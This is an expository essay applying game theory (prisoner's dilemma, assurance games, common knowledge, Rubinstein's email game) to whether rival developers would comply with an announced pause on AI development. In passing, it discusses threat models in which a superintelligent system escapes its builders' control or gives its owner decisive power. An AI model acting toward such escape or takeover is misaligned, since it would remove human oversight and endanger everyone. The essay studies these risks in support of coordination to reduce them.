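# Common knowledge and compliance with announced restrictions on powerful technology

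## The decision facing each party to a restriction

A restriction on a technology is an announced pause, ban or limit on developing it, whether or not it has the force of law. Each party it covers can either comply or breach it by continuing development, openly or in secret. A party usually has to choose before it knows what the others will do, though the right choice may depend on what they do. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such choices, has two simple models that fit this situation: the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. It also has a precise definition of what it takes for several people to know something together, which is called common knowledge. A public announcement is the usual way to create it.

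Take the smallest case. A government asks two developers of the same technology, A and B, to stop work for a year. Neither can see into the other's laboratory, and each decides alone. For A the year can end in four ways, and each has a payoff, a number that is higher the more A likes the outcome:

- C, when both comply;
- T, when A breaches and B complies (T for "temptation");
- R, when both breach and race each other;
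- S, when A complies and B breaches (S for "sucker").

B faces the same four outcomes from the other side. The developers need not be selfish, because a payoff includes whatever a developer cares about, which may be profit, national standing, public safety or some mixture of these. The letters used for the payoffs vary by author. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses R (for "reward") for the payoff called C above, and P (for "punishment") for the one called R.

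### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose first that C = 4, T = 5, R = 2 and S = 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by complying and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by breaching. Breaching is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to predict what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both breach and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had complied.

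Any payoffs with T above C, C above R and R above S have this structure, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker made up to explain the game, about two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had kept silent.

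An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The race is an equilibrium because a developer that stops while the other continues lowers its own payoff from 2 to 0. Joint compliance is not an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by resuming work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for breaching requires each party to know only its own payoffs. Even if A fully trusted B to comply, A would do better by breaching.

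### The assurance game

If T falls from 5 to 3 and the other three numbers stay the same, breaching against a developer that has stopped is worth less than stopping too. T might be lower perhaps because an accident would hurt the developer that caused it as much as anyone.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaches** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by complying and 3 by breaching, so A should comply. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by breaching, so A should breach. Each developer's best choice now depends on what the other does. The two equilibria are both complying, where either developer would fall from 4 to 3 by breaching alone, and both breaching, where either would fall from 2 to 0 by complying alone. The other two outcomes are unstable because either developer would gain by switching alone.

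Both developers prefer joint compliance to the race, but the race is just as stable once they are in it. This is the assurance game, with C above T and R above S. It is often called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need each other to catch a deer but may be tempted away by a hare. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a boat, where rowing is worth the effort only if the other man rows too. To switch from hunting hares to hunting stags, each hunter has to change his mind about what the other will do, and Skyrms acknowledges that standard game theory does not explain how or why that would happen.

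### How much confidence compliance requires

The assurance game does give an exact answer to a narrower question, which is how sure A must be of B before complying is worth it. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will comply. If A complies, it gets C with probability p and S otherwise, so on average it can expect

pC + (1 − p)S.

If A breaches, it can expect

pT + (1 − p)R.

Complying is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

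p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S).

On the left is what A gains by having complied if B complies too, weighted by the chance that B does. On the right is what A loses by having stopped alone, weighted by the chance that B goes on. Solving for p gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of B's compliance at which complying is worthwhile:

p ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, R − S is 2 and C − T is 1, so the required confidence is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A developer that puts the chance of the other's compliance at 90% can expect 3.6 from complying and 2.9 from breaching, so it should comply. A developer that puts the chance at 50% can expect 2 from complying and 2.5 from breaching, so it should breach, even though the outcome it most prefers is for both to comply.

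Game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it is better when the other party is equally likely to comply or breach. Breaching is risk-dominant in this game, as it is in any assurance game where a party loses more by complying when the other breaches than it gains by complying when the other complies (R − S > C − T). Skyrms's hunters are in a slightly worse position than the developers. A shared stag is worth 4 to each of them, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a failed stag hunt is worth 0. The formula gives 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%, which Skyrms reports as the tipping point in a large population. Stag hunting spreads when the share of stag hunters is above 75%, and hare hunting takes over when it is below.

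Risk dominance does not predict people's choices well, though. In a series of experiments that Skyrms describes, stag hunting was the most common choice in the first round even when it was the riskier one. After that, groups that started with enough stag hunters nearly always ended up with only stag hunters, and groups that started with too few moved toward hunting hare. But a party that judges each option by its worst possible result breaches in every assurance game, however good joint compliance would be, because the worst result of complying is S, the lowest payoff in the table.

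In a larger group, each party needs more confidence in each of the others. Hume remarked that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share and that a thousand hardly could. Suppose there are ten other developers and complying pays off only if all ten comply, with the payoffs otherwise as before. A then needs to believe there is at least a 2/3 chance that all ten will comply. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 96% sure of each.

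If the developers play the prisoner's dilemma only once, no amount of confidence that B will comply makes complying worthwhile for A. C − T is −1, so A loses a point by complying even if B is certain to comply, and it loses two if B breaches. The formula gives a required probability of 2 / (−1 + 2) = 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Some philosophers object that if B thinks very much as A does, A's own decision is evidence about B's, so A should not use the same p for both of its options. If the two developers are certain to choose alike, A gets 4 by complying and 2 by breaching. The usual reply is that A's decision has no effect on B's and that, whatever B does, A does better by breaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both positions still have committed defenders. That disagreement is reason enough not to base a restriction on the first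 argument, which would help only if the developers themselves accepted it.

### What the parties know about each other

In the assurance game, then, the decision depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate because B is making the same calculation. B will comply only if it thinks the chance that A will comply is at least 2/3. So A has to ask what B expects A to do, which depends in turn on what B thinks A expects B to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the same regress with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a husband and wife lose each other in a department store and each must work out where the other will think to look.

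A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, even if they don't know that the others do. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The difference can change what people do. In a three-diner version of a picnic puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cathy and Jennifer have barbecue sauce on their faces and Mark is clean. Each diner can see the others' faces but not their own, and nobody comments on what they see. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped it off. All three already knew that someone was messy, because each could see at least one messy face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but at the second, Cathy and Jennifer both reach for a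 napkin.

Cathy reasons that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would have seen two clean faces, concluded from the cook's announcement that she was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. Jennifer did not, so Cathy must be messy. Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy. Before the announcement, each of them knew that someone was messy, but Cathy could not be sure that Jennifer knew it, and so could learn nothing from Jennifer's sitting still. If the cook had whispered the same sentence to each diner privately, nobody would have moved at the second ring either.

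The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term in *Convention* (1969), where he used common knowledge to explain how people keep to conventions such as those of language. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gave the idea a compact mathematical form, although the sociologist Morris Friedell had published a mathematical treatment some years earlier. Aumann's version replaces the endless list with a test. The test starts with the actual state of affairs and adds every state that one of the people cannot rule out. It then adds every state that someone could not rule out if one of those states were the actual one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all of these states. At the picnic, Cathy cannot rule out that she is clean. If she were clean, Jennifer could not rule out that she herself was clean too, in which case nobody would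 be messy. So before the cook speaks, "someone is messy" fails the test after two steps. His announcement removes the state in which everyone is clean, and the fact then passes.

*Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen, 2023) explains that Lewis's more modest definition rests on what people have reason to believe. Some state of affairs, such as a speech that everyone attends, has to give everyone reason to believe three things: that it took place, that everyone else has reason to believe it took place, and that the fact in question is true. Given some shared standards of reasoning, the whole chain of reasons to believe follows from those conditions. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because the resulting beliefs need not be true. Two developers who promise on the same stage to stop work can therefore give each other every reason to expect compliance even if one of them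 is lying.

In Lewis's version, common knowledge doesn't require anyone to hold an endless chain of beliefs in mind, since people can have reasons for beliefs that they never spell out. There is also some evidence that ordinary people infer common knowledge from seeing that an event is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who notice a coffee spill. They then asked whether one guard would be justified in a belief of the form "she knows that I know that she knows", nested eighteen levels deep. When the guards had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that he would. When each had seen it from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5% still wrongly agreed. The gap is wide, although the sample is small.

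### Two questions for any announcement

Each party to an announced restriction must judge whether it would be better off complying if the others comply and, separately, whether it can count on them to do so.

The answer to the first question depends on whether C is above T, and a public announcement on its own changes neither number. The answer has to be yes for both developers. Suppose A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and B has the assurance payoffs. A will breach. If B knows A's payoffs and knows that A acts on them, B will expect this and breach too, even though it would prefer to stop if A were a developer like itself and also stopped. In this case, better information about A makes B less willing to comply. If B is unsure which kind of developer it faces, it should comply only if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that A has assurance payoffs and will stop.

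Even if the answer to the first question is yes for both sides, the second is still open. The payoff table has two equilibria even when A and B have common knowledge of the restriction and the whole table. They also need a shared expectation that both will stop, with a probability of at least 2/3 given these payoffs, and small doubts about what the other side knows can be enough to destroy that expectation.

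## When stopping is in each party's own interest

The danger of a technology can be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including whoever caused it, lowers T, and if the expected harm is large enough, T falls below C. The same chance lowers R and S, because a developer is harmed no matter whose project causes the catastrophe. C does not change, provided that the catastrophe cannot happen while both developers have stopped.

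Breaching is also more tempting the more the winner gains over the loser. A developer with a long lead has less reason to hurry than one with a rival close behind. Hurrying gains a developer less if luck largely decides who builds the technology first, or if nobody knows whether it is possible.

Most models that combine these things are about AI. They usually consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

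### How rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) built a simple model from which many later ones descend. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

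The teams in this model choose how careful to be, but they cannot stop. They are less careful when enmity is high or when μ is low, which makes risk-taking matter much more than skill. They can also become less careful when they know more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

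A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low. The more capable team wins, so the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes large risks whenever the race is close, even if both teams are strong. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When enmity is lower, private capabilities can be more dangerous than public ones. With e and μ both at 0.5, the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

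In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so the state has less reason to do it. Public information is then safer than private information. Some rivals learn that they are close and take more risks, but others learn that they are far apart and compete less, and the second effect is larger. In one worked example, public information is safer below a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

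Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. Instead, the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind in a close race, and they hurried to catch up. These cases illustrate the model and were not chosen to test it, but they suggest that the effect of revealing capabilities depends on what those capabilities are. This matters for a restriction because an inspector checking a state's compliance may also learn how far it has got.

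In both models, a disaster is at most as bad as losing to the most hated rival possible. This leaves out the possibility that a disaster would be worse, which is the consideration most likely to make a state want to stop.

### Pausing or racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be much worse than losing. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or race toward superintelligence. Four variables determine the payoffs:

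- the capability gap, which is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth;
- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing;
- L, the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 (the paper uses the letter C for this cost);
- σ, the uncertainty about the technology, which reduces how much a given lead counts.

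A win carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winning state raced and none if it paused, but pausing makes a win less likely. The 15% is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so C is 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and T is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15L). If both race, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but there is a 15% chance of catastrophe whoever wins, so R is 0.425 − 0.15L. A state that pauses alone wins only 18% of the time, and the other 82% of the time it shares the 15% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the results for several values of L, along with the required confidence.

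| L | Both pause (C) | Race alone (T) | Both race (R) | Pause alone (S) | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | no level is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.50 | −0.41 | −0.93 | −0.92 | none needed |

At L = 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game when L rises above about 1.6. When L is above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the rival races.

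These two thresholds come from a pair of general formulas. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state does at least as well by pausing alongside a pausing rival if

L ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1,

and by pausing against a racing rival if

L ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1,

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Depending on where L falls for each state, there are four possible situations. Both states race if L is too low. If L is high enough, both pause. Between the two there can be a trust problem, where each state would pause if it could count on the other. The fourth situation arises only when one state is ahead: the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

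Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W and σ as before. The leader is willing to pause if the laggard does, whatever L is, and once L passes about 1.4 it pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard won't pause until L reaches about 3.6, so between those values it races alone. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause in any case. A clear lead therefore makes it harder to get both states to stop than at parity, where an L of 1.6 can be enough, but it also removes the trust problem that evenly matched states face until L reaches 8.9. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, likewise makes the laggard's behaviour depend on how capable it is and how hostile the competitors are.

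Lowering the stakes helps. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has a larger effect, bringing them down to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. σ therefore represents luck, as decisiveness does in the earlier model. Modelling the chance that the technology is impossible would take a fifth variable.

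"Pause" also has an unusual meaning here, because a state that pauses can still win. A leader with the 88% advantage wins 62% of the time even if it pauses while the laggard races. Pausing in this sense is closer to slowing down to make the work safe than to closing laboratories. A restriction that required a complete stop would have different payoffs, and that difference matters for the case against pausing.

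The paper lists several other simplifications. The states choose once and never respond to each other's progress, so the model leaves out any reaction to a breach. It includes only two states, and according to the paper, more competitors would probably make pausing harder to sustain. Both states consider a catastrophe equally bad, and each behaves as a single decision-maker, with no elections or rival ministries. The race also ends when one state builds superintelligence, although in reality the other might still build its own later.

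The case for a pause therefore depends on what governments believe L to be. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of L are rising, and cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government would put L above 1.6, let alone 8.9. Roussel and colleagues also say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

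### The race as a trust problem

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence imply that racing has major drawbacks. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that people who want the United States to race usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

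If a system could overwhelm the world's armies and rivals know this, they have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, since success would leave them defenceless. Such a system would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The military advantage would probably be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which is when control is hardest. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. A state that races alone faces all three dangers, so Katzke and Futerman put T, the payoff from racing alone, well below C, the payoff from mutual restraint. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

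Their example sets C at 10, T at 2, R at 1 and S at 0. The required confidence is then 1 / (8 + 1), or about 11%, so a state should stop even if it thinks its rival will probably race. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If C were 2.5 and the other values stayed the same, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the required confidence would be 67%.

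Another of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival can end up racing. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese success as no better than a loss of control, so building is safer. If it put the chance of China building it below 10%, stopping would be safer.

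### The argument that pausing is always worse

Some opponents of a pause argue that it is a dominated choice, one that leaves a party worse off whatever its rival does. Their argument has three premises. First, the race ends once one party's capability is too far ahead for anyone to catch up, so nobody can punish a breach in a later round. Second, compliance is impossible to check, because safety research looks like capability research and runs on the same computers. Third, winning the race is worth far more than anything the parties could gain from joint restraint.

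The game's ending would be a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma, where the threat of later punishment can hold the parties to a restriction. Parties in an assurance game don't need that threat, because a party that expects the other to stop has no reason to breach, even if the two never deal with each other again. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, and joint pausing is still an equilibrium when a catastrophe would be harmful enough.

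Poor monitoring lowers a party's confidence that the other will comply, but it does not by itself change the payoffs. If a party can see nothing of its rival's work, it may well be right to race if it needs to be two-thirds sure of the rival's compliance, but it may not be if it needs to be only 11% sure. Obeying a restriction that nobody can check is therefore risky, but it is not a dominated strategy. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a project on this scale could stay hidden, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing.

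In a more sophisticated version of the argument, nobody can estimate these probabilities, so a party should choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Its proponents take the worst regret to be that of having paused while a rival won, but a party can also regret having raced when the other would have stopped. In an assurance game, the greatest regret is R − S from complying and C − T from breaching, so the rule favors the risk-dominant choice, which is not always breaching. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the two regrets are 1 and 8, so the rule favors complying.

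The argument does depend on the size of the prize, since a large enough prize puts T above C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a race and 0 for stopping alone. The view assumes that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. Without such an advantage, losing the race would be much less frightening, because other countries could resist together and might catch up in time.

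Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Capabilities would have to leap ahead, because rivals could keep pace or interfere if they grew gradually. The new system would also have to defeat the threat of nuclear retaliation. Neither condition is impossible, but a sudden leap also raises the chance of losing control, so an argument for a larger prize is often an argument for a larger danger too. Models that fix the danger at 15% whatever the prize leave out this connection.

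Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to argue against relying at all on the danger of catastrophe to make either side stop. In the model, each side decides when to deploy AGI while the other is already racing, and the side that comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both sides equally, whoever caused it, so the loss appears in the payoffs of both leading and following and cancels out when a side compares them. Making the catastrophe worse therefore gives neither side a reason to wait, and only widens what Tan calls the suicide region, the range of conditions in which both rush to deploy even though the expected value of deployment is negative.

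The same cancellation appears in the model of pausing and racing if a pause means a complete stop. Suppose a state that stops has no chance of winning, and each state still values a joint stop at 0.5. With W = 1 and a 15% risk, R is 0.425 − 0.15L and S is −0.15L. Their difference is 0.425 whatever L is, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make a state stop when its rival is certain to race, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way. In the original version, a state did pause at very high values of L, but only because it still had an 18% chance of finishing first without a catastrophe.

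When the rival is willing to stop, the cost does not cancel. C − T is now 0.15L − 0.35, which grows with L, so the required confidence falls from 52% at L = 5 to 14% at L = 20. Tan's result is compatible with the case for a pause because the two concern different moments. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the sides choose before the race begins and joint restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

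The disagreement is about how certain the rival is to race. Tan assumes the other side will accelerate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they call that certainty implausible, and wrote in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet begun. They add that a state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. If the race has begun, L alone will not stop it. Stopping it also requires changing what each side expects of the other or what it gets by winning. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or having the winner share the prize.

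### How people behave in a race

None of these models shows how people would choose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

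A winner that had made unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The 338 participants in the main analysis made the unsafe choice 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference, and participants' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict unsafe play.

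People played unsafe equally often when the maximum risk was 0.6 and when it was 0.9, even though the incentive to play safe was much stronger at 0.9. Suppose that each player could only play safe throughout or unsafe throughout, and that the game lasted its average of nine rounds. If r is the maximum risk, two safe players get 59 each and two unsafe players get 68(1 − r) each. When they differ, the unsafe player gets 121.6(1 − r) and the safe one gets 5.4. Joint safe play is an equilibrium if r is at least 0.515, and joint unsafe play is one if r is at most 0.921. Between these values the players are in an assurance game, where each does better by playing safe only if confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required is 68% when r is 0.6 and only 3% when r is 0.9.

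Real participants had more options than that. A player could choose unsafe once and then copy the opponent, finishing half a step ahead of someone who always plays safe and winning the prize at very little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also considered players who copy their opponent's last move. With copying included, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy, and two players who do that never choose unsafe. So even with copying, theory predicts a large drop in unsafe play between 60% and 90% risk, which did not occur.

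The opponent's previous move did predict people's choices. In one analysis, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played unsafe as after the opponent had played safe. The researchers ran this exploratory analysis after their predictions had failed, and the result may partly reflect differences between pairs. In the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, which allows for such differences, the effect was smaller and just missed significance.

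The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was linked to more unsafe play in some versions of the analysis, but the link was significant only in one that also accounted for each player's opening move. The 10% group was also added later, so its higher rate of unsafe play is an exploratory finding.

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so a player could avoid it by coming second. In the models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe would also hurt the loser, so falling behind offers no protection. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a rival's conduct than about whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain them.

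*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two-player race with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people, and each model's play varied much less than the human group's. These results are exploratory too, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

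## How small doubts can undo a restriction that everyone wants

Suppose two developers are in an assurance game, and both know it. One writes to the other to propose a pause, and the other writes back to agree. If messages sometimes get lost, this exchange may not be enough to bring about a pause, however long it continues.

### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists came across this difficulty in the 1970s while designing networks that sometimes lose messages. The usual version is about two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy city. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. They can communicate only by messengers, who must cross enemy territory and may not get through.

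The first general sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. He can't tell whether the messenger arrived, so he waits for a reply. The second general replies, but he can't tell whether his reply arrived, and he expects the first general to stay in camp if it didn't. So he waits for a confirmation, and the first general then wants to know whether that confirmation arrived.

No plan can solve this problem if the generals insist on never attacking alone. Suppose some plan did lead both to attack, and take the case in which they attack after the fewest successful deliveries. If the last messenger to arrive had been captured instead, the general who sent him would have noticed no difference, so he would still have attacked. The other general would have attacked too, since the plan never lets anyone attack alone. Both would then have attacked after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the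 assumption that we chose the case with the fewest. The contradiction is avoided only if the fewest is zero, which means that the generals would attack without having heard from each other.

In 1990, the computer scientists Joe Halpern and Yoram Moses explained that the generals need common knowledge of the plan, but each message delivered adds only one more level of "he knows that I know".

A developer considering a pause needs less certainty than these generals. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, it is willing to stop if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other developer will, so a few confirmations might seem enough.

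### A pause arranged by email

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how small doubts can undo a restriction that everyone wants. The version here changes the payoffs to fit a pause. A technology is either harmless or dangerous, and at first both developers think the two equally likely. If it is harmless, each developer gets 2 points more from racing than from stopping, whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0.

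Only A finds out whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a message to B. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to stop or race.

If ε is 1%, the computers send 100 messages on average. Once the first has arrived, both developers know about the danger. Once the second has arrived, A knows that B knows, and the third tells B that A knows this. Even so, both developers race, however many messages have arrived. The proof starts with the case in which there is nothing to send:

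1. If the technology is harmless, A races, because racing is better whatever B does.
2. If B has received nothing, then either the technology is harmless, or it is dangerous and A's message got lost. B puts the chance that it is harmless at 1 / (1 + ε), or 99%. By stopping, B would have a 99% chance of losing 2 points and at best a 1% chance of gaining 1, so it races.
3. If A has sent one message and received no reply, then either A's message got lost, which had a probability of ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which had a probability of (1 − ε)ε. The chance that A's own message got lost is therefore ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε], which simplifies to 1 / (2 − ε), or about 50.3%. In that case B has received nothing and races. A can be at most 49.7% sure that B will stop, and it needs to be 67% sure, so it races.
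4. If B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, then either the confirmation got lost or A's next message did. By the same calculation, there is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation got lost. A then has one unanswered message and races, so B races too.

The same step applies to a developer that has sent two or more messages. Its last message went unanswered, and that message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the answer, because an answer can only get lost if the message arrived. A more reliable network would hardly help. Even if only one message in a million got lost, the developer's confidence that its last message arrived would still be just under 50%.

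The result holds only if each developer needs to be more than about 50% sure that the other will stop. With the payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 that Katzke and Futerman use, a developer needs to be only 11% sure. A can then stop whenever it learns of the danger, even without a reply, because there is a 49.7% chance that B has received its message. B can stop whenever it has received a message. The chain of reasoning fails at the third step, and joint stopping is an equilibrium, though racing is still one too.

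Even with the original payoffs, the developers could manage a pause by turning off the confirmations. Suppose that A's computer sends one message and B's computer never replies. A knows there is a 99% chance that B received the message, and if B stops whenever it receives one, that is more than enough for A to stop. When B receives the message, it knows that A is aware of the danger and will stop. Confirmations do harm because they lead A to expect a reply. If none arrives, A's confidence that B received the message falls from 99% to below 50%.

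Rubinstein described the example as paradoxical, and the full induction is a poor description of how people think. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite experiments in which people did not reason through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. Two developers that had exchanged fifty confirmations might well comply with the restriction. But the early steps are short enough for anyone to follow, and a developer whose first message went unanswered has an ordinary reason to hesitate.

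The problem extends beyond pairs of computers. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Negotiators who settle a restriction through a series of smaller meetings could be in a similar position.

### How much shared belief is enough

Developers can act without being certain, so something weaker than common knowledge can be enough for them. The standard substitute is common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet developed in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). A fact is common p-belief in a group if each member puts its probability at p or higher, each member is also at least p sure that all the members do this, and so on without end.

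Common p-belief can be checked without going through the levels. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, everyone is at least p sure both that it has happened and that the fact in question is true. In the email game without confirmations, one such event is that the technology is dangerous and B has received A's message. When this happens, B is certain of it, A is 99% sure of it, and both are certain of the danger, so the danger is common 0.99-belief. With confirmations, this event no longer qualifies, because A may have received no reply and be only 49.7% sure that its message arrived. No other event qualifies for any p of one half or more, so the danger is never common p-belief at those values.

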